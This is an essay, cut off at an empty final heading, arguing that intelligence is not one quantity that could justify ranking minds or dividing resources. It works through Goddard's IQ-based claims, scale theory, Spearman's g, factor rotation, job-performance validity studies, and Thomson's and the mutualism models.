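# Intelligence as a single measurable quantity: the case against ranking minds and dividing resources by it

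## The claim that intelligence is one quantity, and the steps it rests on

In ordinary speech, intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. Psychologists have scored it since the early twentieth century, when Alfred Binet published the first practical tests, and the best-known score is the intelligence quotient, or IQ. As testing developed, so did the larger idea that such a score measures the amount of one real thing, that people, animals and machines all have it in different amounts, and that those with more of it have a better claim on resources.

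Few people have defended all of that in one place. The American psychologist Henry Goddard came close, for human beings, in a 1920 book. History Matters' *The Facts Must Be Faced* reprints the pages where Goddard answers a well-off socialist who thinks it unjust to live among carpets and pictures while a labourer lives in a hovel. Goddard replies that the labourer may have "a ten year intelligence while you have a twenty", so demanding the same home for both is as absurd as demanding a graduate fellowship for every labourer. Goddard calls equal shares of wealth just as absurd, and would take the vote from the "feebleminded". Later writers applied the ranking to machines. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, treats a model's intelligence as growing with the log of the resources put into it. The computer scientist Richard Sutton told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that, inevitably, "the most intelligent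 things around would gain resources and power".

Put together as one argument, the idea has five steps:

1. Performances on different mental tasks go together: people who do well on one tend to do well on the others.
2. One capacity causes this.
3. That capacity comes in amounts.
4. The same amounts apply to all kinds of minds.
5. A mind with more of it has a stronger claim on resources.

Each step can fail while all the earlier ones hold. For example, correlated performances may not have a single cause. Psychologists call the correlations the positive manifold, and the statistical dimension that best summarises them the general factor, or *g*. A single cause would produce such a pattern, but so would abilities that help one another grow. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014) describes a model in which memory, spatial ability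 and language skills strengthen each other during childhood, so the scores end up correlated without a single cause. Kovacs and Conway (2016) add that if there is a cause behind *g*, nobody has identified it.

Even if there is one cause, it need not come in amounts. Being a native speaker of French raises a pupil's marks in vocabulary, spelling and conversation, but it is closer to a yes-or-no matter than to a quantity. Joel Michell (1997) objects to step 3 on roughly these grounds. He argues that whether a psychological attribute has the structure of a quantity is an empirical question, and that psychologists began assigning numbers without answering it.

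Even if intelligence comes in amounts among humans, the same measure may not work for other kinds of minds. Lung capacity in litres works well enough as a measure for humans, horses and whales. But a trout breathes with gills, so its lung capacity is zero however well it breathes.

Finally, even if one scale covered every mind, a mind's place on it would not settle what that mind is entitled to. Height in centimetres applies to people, giraffes and cranes, but it doesn't determine who should get a house. Thomas Jefferson made this point about intelligence in 1809, in *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Grégoire*. Jefferson, who held people in slavery, had voiced doubts about the natural abilities of Black people. In the letter, he hoped those doubts would be refuted, but wrote that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". He added that Newton surpassed others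 in understanding but was not for that reason lord of their persons or property.

### Why no measurement reaches step 5

Step 5 is a moral claim. Even a perfect measurement of intelligence would establish only who has how much, and someone would still have to argue that having more is a reason to get more resources. Goddard's argument about homes needs the factual premise that people on a lower mental level could not enjoy the better home, and the moral premise that homes should go to whoever enjoys them. The argument about wealth uses a different factual premise, that people of low intelligence would waste the money. Either factual premise could be false without changing the ranking.

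The same ranking can support opposite conclusions. In other passages of the 1920 book, reproduced in New Learning Online's *Goddard on IQ*, Goddard says that "the intelligent group must do the planning and organizing for the mass", and also that its attitude towards people on lower levels must be philanthropic. He therefore uses the same scores to decide who should have authority and who should get help. Someone who cared mainly about need could accept all of Goddard's measurements and still give most of the resources to people with low scores.

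Sutton's remark about the most intelligent things gaining power is a prediction, and predicting who will gain power doesn't show who should have it. Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton, at a 2023 conference, also made a moral case for freeing some AI systems, but that case rests on a comparison with free individuals who live together despite differing goals. When the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas objected there to equating intelligence with hierarchy and power, Sutton agreed that the point was to avoid dominance.

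### Order, distance and ratio

Whether a capacity "comes in amounts" depends on what kind of scale fits it. Three kinds matter here, and a single foot race can illustrate them all. Three runners start at 14:00 and finish at 14:40, 14:41 and 15:00.

The runners' places, first, second and third, form an ordinal scale, which records who beat whom but not by how much. Their finishing times on the clock, 14:40, 14:41 and 15:00, form an interval scale, on which equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the attribute. The second gap is therefore nineteen times the first, but the zero is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call 15:00 a multiple of 14:40. Their running times of 40, 41 and 60 minutes form a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so we can say that the last runner took one and a half times as long as the winner.

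Temperature can be measured on an interval scale, such as Celsius, or a ratio scale, such as Kelvin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the Celsius zero does not mark an absence of temperature. On the Kelvin scale, which has a true zero, the two readings are about 333 and 303, so the hotter object is about a tenth hotter. The entry also distinguishes scales precisely, by which changes to the numbers lose no information. On a ratio scale, the numbers can be multiplied by any positive number, as when converting inches to centimetres. On a linear interval scale, a constant can also be added, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. On an ordinal scale, the numbers can be changed in any way that keeps their order.

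That last freedom is a problem for averages, which many scores for minds are, because changing the labels on an ordinal scale can reverse which average is higher. Mineralogists rank hardness on the Mohs scale, from 1 for talc to 10 for diamond, by finding which mineral scratches which. *Hard headedness* (2014) also gives finer hardness figures, which show that the steps between ranks are far from equal: talc has 1, topaz (rank 8) has 200, corundum (rank 9) has 400, and diamond (rank 10) has 1,500. By Mohs rank, a diamond and a piece of talc average 5.5, while two topazes average 8. By the finer figures, the diamond and talc average about 750, while the topazes average 200.

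An intelligence test that only ranks people leaves open whether intelligence is a quantity. The scratch test for hardness only ranks minerals, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from this that hardness is not a quantity. Other tests, such as those of Vickers and Knoop, allow ratio scales for hardness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*.

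The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who drew up the standard classification of scales, classed raw test scores as ordinal. The table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists standard scores, which include modern IQs, under interval, with a question mark after them. Test scores are not classed as ratio measurements. An IQ locates a person relative to the average of a reference group, which testers set at 100, and as the newsletter Notes from the Circus points out, a person who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of a person who scores 70.

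### Rankings with gaps in them

All three kinds of scale assume that any two things can be put in order. A ranking that does this is called a total order. Runners in a single race can be ranked this way, but competitors across several events often can't.

Suppose Ana runs 100 metres in 11.0 seconds and throws a javelin 50 metres, while Ben runs 11.5 and throws 60. These results alone do not make either the better athlete. One competitor, or one mind, dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Cleo, who runs 10.8 and throws 65, dominates both Ana and Ben. Dominance gives a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. Here Cleo ranks above the other two, but Ana and Ben are not ranked relative to each other.

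The usual way to close such a gap is an aggregate score, one number made by weighting and combining results on several tasks. With one point for each tenth of a second under 13 seconds and one for each metre beyond 40, Ben beats Ana by 35 to 30. If the points for running are tripled, Ana wins by 70 to 65. Cleo comes first under any positive weights because she dominates both, but the order of Ana and Ben depends on the weights chosen.

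In *The Reliability Of Intelligence Tests* (1922), the journalist Walter Lippmann imagined a committee of two football coaches, a boxing promoter and a golf writer, told to devise a one-hour test of the true athletic capacity of all men for the whole of their careers. They could certainly produce a test, but it would be odd to think they had discovered a quantity called athleticism.

The linear model of intelligence is the view that all minds can be placed, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. It requires either that in nearly every pair of minds, one is at least as good as the other at everything, or that there is a good reason to weight different abilities in one particular way.

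### The score and the thing scored

A test score can differ from the attribute it is meant to measure, just as a thermometer left in the sun reads higher than the air temperature. The difference is harder to check for intelligence because it is a construct, a theoretical attribute that psychologists infer from test results and never observe directly. Goddard distinguished inborn intelligence from acquired knowledge, but conceded that probably no existing test was entirely free of the influence of knowledge. One of the questions asked whether cats are useful because they catch mice, because they are gentle or because they are afraid of dogs. A clever person who had never lived near cats might get it wrong.

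Step 4 requires one attribute that stays recognisably the same in very different things, as length does. Lippmann argued in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922) that people have learned to isolate length and weight, whether in an army of soldiers, a heap of bricks or a collection of molecules, but that nobody had done the same for intelligence. By his account, the tester guesses which puzzles require intelligence, tries them on children and keeps, for each age, those that about sixty per cent can solve. The statistics have improved a great deal since then, but the contrast with length still illustrates what step 4 requires.

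### Realists and pluralists

Views on these steps fall into two broad camps, which *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls realist and pluralist. Realists hold that intelligence is a single, universal capacity measurable in all systems. Pluralists hold that it is many capacities, each tied to its context, with no common measure. The paper's realist examples include Arthur Jensen's treatment of *g* as a unified cognitive capacity, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formula for the intelligence of any agent, and François Chollet's ARC puzzles for testing general problem-solving. Its pluralist examples include Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, Gerd Gigerenzer's work on rules of thumb that suit particular environments, and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell's criticism of the idea that narrow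 successes are first steps towards general intelligence.

Realists have a good argument from the tests. McNemar (1964) noted that general intelligence tests built on differing definitions correlate with one another about as highly as their reliability permits, and inferred that they measure the same function, whatever their designers thought. Realists can argue similarly about AI. If bigger models improve on many unlike tasks together, a shared capacity is a natural explanation. Realists can also take literally sentences such as "a chimpanzee is more intelligent than a frog", which most people believe.

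Pluralists start from the variety of mental abilities. Edward Thorndike (1920) compared intelligence to the mineral wealth of a state, which a full survey would have to assess metal by metal, and proposed three intelligences for practical purposes: mechanical, social and abstract. The comparison is a little awkward for pluralists, since a state's minerals do have a total value in dollars. But that total depends on prices set by buyers, just as a single intelligence score depends on weights that someone has to choose.

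Animals give the pluralist a stronger case. Oldenburg and colleagues use the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. The same method would do badly in a forest, where landmarks work better, so which navigator is best seems to depend on the environment. Realists reply that ants and humans use different means to solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a category the observer imposes on creatures that face different problems. The two sides disagree about whether problems exist independently of the agents that have them, and better maze data would not settle that.

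Oldenburg and colleagues describe a drawback of pluralism. If every strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Many researchers hold a position between pluralism and the view that intelligence is one quantity. For example, a researcher may believe that a single process underlies all intelligence but still test one domain at a time because no universal measure is feasible yet.

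Neither pluralists nor realists have to accept or reject all five steps of the argument. A pluralist can accept that human test scores correlate. A realist of the kind Oldenburg and colleagues describe believes there is one optimal way to turn computing resources into performance, but need not believe that all systems fall on one line. A realist who accepts steps 1 to 4 can still agree with Jefferson about step 5.

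### Boring's definition

One way to avoid the quarrel is to define intelligence by the test. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that measurable intelligence must, at the start, be "the capacity to do well in an intelligence test". He meant this as a disciplined starting point, to be widened as evidence came in, though people often quote it as a joke or a blunder. The evidence would come from giving many people both the test and some other task, then correlating their performances. Boring also described intelligence as a common factor in many abilities, something like power in physics, and said tests could measure it "roughly although not very finely".

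Boring's definition gives steps 1 to 3 a definite subject, but it cannot justify step 4. Boring saw this in the case of animals, where learning a maze calls on a special ability and does not count as a test of intelligence until that ability is found to correlate with the others. This correlation is hard to establish because rats cannot take a vocabulary test. Simply declaring the maze to be the rat's intelligence test changes the concept while keeping its name. The physicist Percy Bridgman, who proposed that a concept means nothing more than the operations for measuring it, accepted this consequence even for length, so that strictly, rulers and light signals would measure two concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) adds that if the test defines the concept, the test is valid by tautology, and nobody can ask whether the maze or the vocabulary list captures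 intelligence better. An AI system can take the human test, so Boring's definition nominally covers it, but the evidence that gives a score its wider meaning is about how abilities correlate in people.

Step 5 is harder to defend. Boring mentioned army surgeons who scored low on the tests but whose value to the army nobody questioned, because they had the knowledge and the skill. It is hard to see why the capacity to do well on a test should entitle anyone to a better house than theirs. Van der Maas and colleagues, who defend a version of Boring's definition, treat an intelligence score as an index, like the Dow Jones average. Testers choose its ingredients for their usefulness in prediction, and the number of books a person owns might be one of them. Such an index could predict success at school quite well, but dividing resources by it would give more to people partly because they already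 had more. Anyone who wants step 5 to sound plausible therefore has to mean something richer by "intelligence", such as understanding or good judgement, and then show that the tests in steps 1 to 3 measured it.

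## How a general factor is extracted from test scores

The evidence that performances on different mental tasks go together starts with the British psychologist Charles Spearman. For *General Intelligence* (1904), Spearman gathered school marks, teachers' opinions and the results of simple sensory tests for small groups of schoolchildren, and calculated how closely each measure correlated with the others. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step, and a correlation of 0 means that one is no help in guessing the other. At one preparatory school the correlations were as follows, where "pitch" is the ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart:

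| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

All fifteen correlations are positive, though some are odd. Musical talent, for example, correlated more strongly with classics than with the ability to distinguish pitches. Researchers have repeatedly found this pattern of positive correlations, called the positive manifold, in batteries of mental tests since then.

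Spearman also noticed that one subject's correlations with the other subjects were a nearly fixed fraction of another's. This would happen if a single factor produced all the correlations, because the correlation between two subjects would then equal the strength of one subject's link to the factor times the strength of the other's. In the table, English's correlation with French is 0.81 times that of classics with French. The fraction is 0.91 for maths, 0.82 for pitch and 0.81 for music, which is close to fixed for such a small school. Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate only because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He estimated that this function accounted for 99% of the differences between pupils in classics, 74% in maths and 49% in music.

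Those percentages rest on a correction for measurement error, which he checked on a case with a known answer. A man and a woman shot at the same series of bands on a target, their hits correlated at 0.52, and the correction raised this to 1.00, as it should have. The correction is more fragile when applied to 24 village children. Ratings of their intelligence correlated with their sensory tests at 0.38. The ratings correlated with one another at 0.55 and the sensory tests at 0.25, so he divided 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25 and got slightly more than 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. He took the true figure to be 1. If the sensory tests had correlated with one another at 0.35, which could easily happen with 24 children, the result would have been 0.87.

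Spearman knew that one factor did not explain everything. The element common to two Latin exercises overlapped only 74% with the element common to two French ones, so each language involved something specific to it.

### Four tests that correlate at 0.5

To see the arithmetic behind a general factor, suppose many people take four tests and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. If each test is rescaled so that its variance, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, is 1, the four tests have a total variance of 4.

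The first principal component is the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person, provided the squares of the weights add up to 1. Without that limit, larger weights would always give a larger variance. The tests are interchangeable here, so each gets a weight of 0.5. The variance of the sum, called the eigenvalue, equals the total of weight × weight × correlation over every ordered pairing of tests, including each test paired with itself at a correlation of 1. That makes 0.25 × (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) = 2.5. The four scores have a total variance of 4, so one number per person accounts for 62.5% of the total variance.

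The first component's share of the variance has to be compared with a baseline. Four uncorrelated tests would still have a first component that accounts for 25% of the variance, and if the tests all correlated with one another at 0.3, it would account for 47.5%. The share also depends on the method, because factor analysis in the strict sense excludes the variance that a test does not share with the others. For four tests that all correlate at 0.5, it produces a common factor that correlates with each test at about 0.71 and accounts for 50% of the variance.

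Nobody should be impressed that all four tests count positively. Any table of all-positive correlations has a first component like that. To see why, suppose that the best weighted sum gave one test a positive weight and another a negative weight. That pair would subtract from the variance, because their correlation is positive. Dropping the minus signs would turn every such subtraction into an addition without changing the squares of the weights, so the new sum would spread people out more than the supposed best one. A zero weight fails too, since giving that test a tiny positive weight would add more variance than it cost. (Mathematicians will recognise a case of the Perron–Frobenius theorem.)

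A researcher who reports that all the correlations are positive, and then that a general component has emerged, has reported the same finding twice. The positive correlations are a real finding, although test makers contribute to them by choosing items partly for correlating with one another, as Jensen (1980) describes. That can't be the whole explanation, since classics and music also correlate, and no test maker designed them to.

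Positive correlations between tests do not show that there is only one ability. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer, in Cato Unbound's *The Fundamental Intuition* (2007), imagines two unrelated abilities, h and i, and tests that each need some of both. All the tests will correlate positively. Suppose tests 1 and 2 each correlate at 0.8 with h and 0.2 with i, and tests 3 and 4 each correlate at 0.2 with h and 0.8 with i. Tests 1 and 2 then correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, as do tests 3 and 4, and every other pair correlates at 0.32. The first principal component has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.68 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 2.32, or 58% of the variance. It would look like a strong general factor, even though the example includes no general ability.

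### Turning the axes

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone showed in the 1930s that the same scores can be described without a general factor. In the example with h and i, the first component runs through the middle of all four tests. A second component, which accounts for 26% of the variance, contrasts tests 1 and 2 with tests 3 and 4. If the two components are the east and north axes of a map, tests 1 and 2 lie 0.76 east and 0.51 north, and tests 3 and 4 lie 0.76 east and 0.51 south.

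If we then rotate both axes by 45 degrees and leave the tests where they are, tests 1 and 2 have loadings of 0.90 on one axis and 0.18 on the other, and tests 3 and 4 have the reverse. Each axis accounts for 42% of the variance, and together they account for 84%, as before. Two separate abilities have replaced the general component. Turkheimer compares g to longitude, which is useful for locating places but is not something a geologist could find on the seabed.

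Thurstone preferred positions of the axes that gave "simple structure", in which each test depends strongly on a few abilities and hardly at all on the rest. In 1938 this led him to a set of largely uncorrelated "primary abilities", including verbal ability and word fluency. Critics of g often end their account there, but Carroll (1995), in *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)*, points out that Thurstone later accepted that the primary abilities correlate and that a higher-order g can account for those correlations.

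In the invented data, one axis can run straight through tests 1 and 2 and the other through tests 3 and 4. Each test then depends on a single ability, which is simpler than 0.8 of one and 0.2 of another, but the two abilities correlate at 0.32 ÷ 0.68, or 0.47. Placing g above them accounts for that correlation. The American psychologist John Carroll arranged human abilities in a hierarchy of this kind, with many specific abilities at the bottom, broader ones above them and g at the top. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which has broad factors such as verbal and spatial ability under g, is the best-known modern version.

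By Carroll's estimate, g typically makes up about half of what a test has in common with other tests. In the invented data the share is 47%, although those data came from two unrelated abilities, h and i. So simple structure is a good rule for finding a tidy description, but that description can be false. Defenders of g can fairly reply that if there were two unrelated abilities, somebody should by now have built one test that needs only h and another that needs only i, and those tests would not correlate. Other explanations might avoid this objection.

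### From a raw score to an IQ

An IQ test gives one person one number. If a ten-year-old gets 41 of 60 questions right, her raw score of 41 means little by itself because the questions may be easy. The tester therefore compares it with the scores of a large sample of ten-year-olds. If 84% of them scored lower, the tester finds the point on a bell curve with 84% of the area below it, which is one standard deviation above the average. The scale sets the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so her IQ is 115. A child who scores higher than half the sample gets 100, and one who scores higher than 98% gets about 131.

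Batteries with several parts usually do this twice, first for each part and then for the total. Every test has a positive weight in the first component, so a plain total ranks people much as g does. In the example with four interchangeable tests, the two rankings are identical.

The bell curve of IQs comes from the way raw scores are converted. Even if most of the ten-year-olds had scored near 55 out of 60, their IQs would form much the same curve, apart from ties. An IQ is therefore a rank expressed as a score, and it takes a further argument to show that IQ points are equal units of anything.

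### Gould's two charges

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked the tradition of ranking people by skull size and test score. He accused it of reification, or treating a statistical summary as a thing located in the brain, and of forcing varied people onto a single ascending scale. His main technical argument was that g can appear with the axes in one position and disappear when they are rotated to another, with no loss of information, so he saw no reason to consider it real. He added that g fits two very different explanations equally well. Some people may be born smarter, or some may have had better schools, more food and more books.

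In his review, *The Debunking of Scientific Fossils and Straw Persons* (1982), the psychologist Arthur Jensen, one of Gould's targets, called the book "a patent example" of its own thesis that ideology biases science. That may be a fair complaint about Gould, but an author's politics doesn't determine whether g is a real thing.

Carroll's reply is more useful. He argues that factor analysts use a noun for g, as physicists do for gravity, without having to believe that it names a physical object. He adds that a factor's role as a cause "is only a hypothesis" until other evidence supports it. He also corrects a factual error by Gould, who wrote that the g above Thurstone's abilities rarely accounts for more than a small percentage of the information in a set of tests. Carroll's figure is about half of the common variance. He says that heredity and environment both contribute, and that factor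 analysis has no bearing on how much.

The reification charge doesn't apply to factor analysis itself, which only summarises the data, but it does apply to anyone who infers a cause from that summary without further evidence. Spearman did this when he came to regard g as a kind of "mental energy", as Science News' *Essence of g* recounts. According to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, most statistical models of intelligence still treat g as a real attribute that causes people's test performance. Carroll grants that anyone who treats a factor as a thing can be in error, so the disagreement with Gould is largely about how many psychologists do it.

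Gould's charge about ranking mostly fails. Carroll answers that science routinely measures and orders things, and that the trouble starts when someone reads worth into the order. That seems right. The charge fits Goddard, who used mental levels to decide who should have a nice house, but not a psychologist who reports that one child outscored another. Still, Carroll's work partly supports Gould. Carroll found many distinct dimensions of ability under g, so two people with the same IQ can have quite different strengths that a single ranking doesn't show.

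### What g accounts for and what it predicts

Conway and colleagues report that g typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests. If ten tests all correlated equally, a first component that accounted for that share would mean a correlation of about 0.33 to 0.56 between each pair. The share is therefore another way of expressing how strongly the tests correlate. This is a large effect by the standards of psychology, and narrower abilities and error account for the other half or so of the variance.

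Jensen (1986), in *g*, reports that the g factors from quite different batteries also correlate highly, provided that the tests are fairly numerous and varied. This consistency matters because a g that changed with every set of tests would be useless, but it is weaker evidence for a single ability than it looks. If two batteries of ten tests each are built from the unrelated abilities h and i, with five h-heavy and five i-heavy tests in each, their totals will correlate at 0.94. If one battery has only h-heavy tests and the other only i-heavy ones, the correlation is 0.45. The agreement between batteries therefore depends heavily on Jensen's proviso. Carroll similarly warns that a g drawn mostly from verbal tests may lean towards verbal ability.

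The best practical argument for g is that it predicts other outcomes. Conway and colleagues list academic achievement, job performance, income, health and longevity among them. The strongest example is school, where IQ scores and grades usually correlate at around 0.5, so IQ scores statistically account for about a quarter of the variance in grades.

For many years, the standard estimate of the correlation between test scores and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. It included a large upward correction for range restriction. A firm that hires only high scorers has employees who differ little in ability, so the correlation among them understates the correlation among applicants. According to Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), the correction was too large because analysts took its size from studies that tested applicants and followed them into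 the job, then applied it to studies of existing employees, where range restriction is usually small. Studies of existing employees made up about 80% of the total. Without the excess correction, the estimate falls to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which pools 153 samples and 40,740 people, all from this century, estimates it at 0.22, or 0.16 before any correction.

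If test scores and job performance both follow bell curves, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen workers does the job better about 67% of the time when the correlation is 0.51, 60% when it is 0.31 and 57% when it is 0.22. With no correlation, the figure would be 50%.

Some specialists reject the lower figures. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the corrections for existing employees. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* objects that employers did hire for ability, and that the new estimates ignore how complex a job is. Sackett and colleagues reply that the missing correction would matter only if firms had hired a tenth of applicants or fewer, using a method that correlated above 0.70 with the test, and it is hard to believe that this was typical. The dispute continued in 2025, when *In defence of cognitive ability testing*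 (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues) argued for the tests' continued use in hiring and admissions.

The critics have a stronger argument about what counts as good job performance. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) cites a large US Army project in which general ability correlated 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers but 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency, both corrected for range restriction. Most of the low correlations for jobs may partly reflect how inaccurately supervisors rate their staff.

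Education may explain some of the decline too. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, compared 649 correlations from four periods and found a steep fall. At the extremes, ability accounted for 42.3% of the differences in job performance in the old corrected figures and 2.6% in recent ones. They attribute this to employers using degrees as a stand-in for ability, which has made applicants for a given job more alike. If so, a test adds little once employers have screened by degree, even if ability matters as much to the work as before.

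None of this requires g to be a real entity. Turkheimer, who thinks practically everything is wrong with the concept, still calls it useful for broad predictions such as job performance. In 1904 Spearman hoped that examiners would weigh general intelligence against honesty, zeal and physical constitution for each post. In the revised figures from Sackett and colleagues, general ability is no longer the best single predictor of job performance. Structured interviews rank first, and the other methods near the top, such as job knowledge tests and work samples, are also specific to the job.

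## Whether the general factor is one thing in the mind

Step 2 of the argument is that one capacity causes the correlations between mental tests. This needs evidence beyond the correlations, because several different mechanisms would produce them.

### Thomson's bonds

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson published one such mechanism in 1916, probably before anyone else, according to *Déjà vu All Over Again* (Matzel, Crawford and Sauce, 2020). Suppose that a mind contains 1,000 small, independent abilities, or "bonds". Each mental test draws on a random half of them, and a person's score is the total strength of those 500 bonds. Any two tests share about 250 bonds, so about half of what makes people differ on one test also makes them differ on the other, and the two scores correlate at about 0.5.

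More generally, suppose test 1 draws on a share p₁ of N bonds, test 2 draws on a share p₂, and the strength of each bond has a variance of 1. The scores then have variances of Np₁ and Np₂. The tests have about Np₁p₂ bonds in common, so their covariance is about Np₁p₂. Dividing this by the square root of Np₁ × Np₂ gives a correlation of about √(p₁p₂).

If every test has p = 0.5, every pair correlates at 0.5, as in the four-test table from the previous section. A factor analyst would find the same g, correlating at 0.71 with each test, although these minds have no general ability.

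Thomson's model also produces the pattern that convinced Spearman, in which one test's correlations are a fixed fraction of another's. Suppose test A draws on 64% of the bonds and test B on 36%. A then correlates at 0.4 with a test that draws on 25% of the bonds, and B correlates with it at 0.3. With a test that draws on 49%, the correlations are 0.56 and 0.42. In both cases, B's correlation is three quarters of A's.

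Tredoux (2025) gives a good defense of g in *A Gaggle of g's*, arguing that Thomson's model restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point, and that Thomson himself disclaimed it as a description of how the mind physically works. The mathematics partly supports Tredoux. The total strength of a person's 1,000 bonds correlates with each test at √p, or 0.71 here, and among people with the same total, the tests no longer correlate. The total therefore plays the same statistical role as Spearman's g.

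But a total is different from a cause. Two people can have the same total with few strengths in common, and strengthening one bond does not strengthen the others. *Measuring mental capacity*, which fits a modern version of Thomson's model to test scores, likewise concludes that this model and the general-factor model are statistically indistinguishable but offer radically different interpretations of how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a notebook page on the subject, suggests looking beyond correlations. With one common factor, people's expected scores on several tests would all lie along a line, whereas with many bonds they could lie anywhere. Errors and the peculiarities of each test scatter the actual scores around any such line, though, so this approach might not do much to distinguish the models.

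Thomson's model has trouble with some facts about tests. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, list three objections from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck:

- Some very narrow tests correlate strongly with g, although a narrow test should need few bonds.
- Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, while some tests that look unrelated correlate highly.
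- Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas damage to shared bonds should impair many.

Thomson's idea that tests draw on bonds purely at random faces objections that a less random version could survive. His central claim is also hard to test. If he was right, tests that each needed only one ability would not correlate, but *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* points out that such pure tests seem impossible to make.

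### Abilities that help one another grow

In van der Maas and colleagues' model, which they call mutualism, abilities start out unrelated and strengthen one another during childhood. Better short-term memory, for example, makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make more efficient use of short-term memory. As a result, even tests that each measured only one ability would correlate. The researchers compare abilities to the features of a lake. If lakes with clean water also tended to have more fish and more plant species, few biologists would look for a general factor of lakes, since these features can sustain one another.

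They borrow their growth equation from models of animal populations:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing. aᵢ sets how quickly it tends to develop, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help, which depends on limits such as the size of the relevant neural system. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i grow, and Σⱼ adds up the help from all the other abilities. The term before the plus sign gives growth that speeds up at first and then levels off as xᵢ approaches Kᵢ. The term after it adds more growth when the other abilities are strong.

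Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends at its own limit plus the help it receives. With two abilities that help each other equally, this gives x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x₁ = (K₁ + MK₂) / (1 − M²)

and x₂ is the same with K₁ and K₂ swapped. The speed a and the starting levels have dropped out.

Suppose two children both have a limit of 10 in maths, but the first has a limit of 6 in reading and the second has a limit of 10. If M is 0.25, they end up at 12.3 and 13.3 in maths. The second child is better at maths only because her limit in reading is higher. If the two limits vary independently and equally across many children, final abilities in maths and reading correlate at 2M/(1 + M²), which is 0.47 when M is 0.25, even though they have no common cause.

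When more abilities help one another, weaker help is enough to produce the correlations. Four abilities that help one another at a strength of about 0.16 give the four-test table. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities, unrelated limits and a strength of only 0.05, and the correlations came out close to 0.5. They then removed the help and correlated the limits instead, as a shared cause would. The results looked almost the same, and a model with one common factor fitted both sets of data well. When they made the help stronger within four groups of abilities than between them, they got four group factors with g above them, much like Carroll's hierarchy.

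In the mutualism simulation, one person may score high overall because of unusually high limits in memory, another because of unusually high limits in language, and a third because none of their limits are low. Van der Maas and colleagues therefore accept g as an index but not as a quantity in the mind. They also show that either an ability that helps all the others or an ability that all the others help can have the highest correlation with g. So a strong correlation between working memory and g doesn't show that working memory is the source of g.

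The mutualism model has weaknesses too. With sixteen equally linked abilities, growth never stops if M reaches 1/15 (about 0.067), so the simulated strength of 0.05 is close to the threshold. At 0.05, the average ability also ends up four times as high as it would have without help, which seems like a lot. Tests that correlate more strongly with g also tend to be more heritable, and mutualism alone does not reproduce this. Van der Maas and colleagues can reproduce it by adding slight correlations, between 0.01 and 0.09, among the genetic influences on different limits, which reintroduces a small amount of common cause.

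### Overlapping processes and networks

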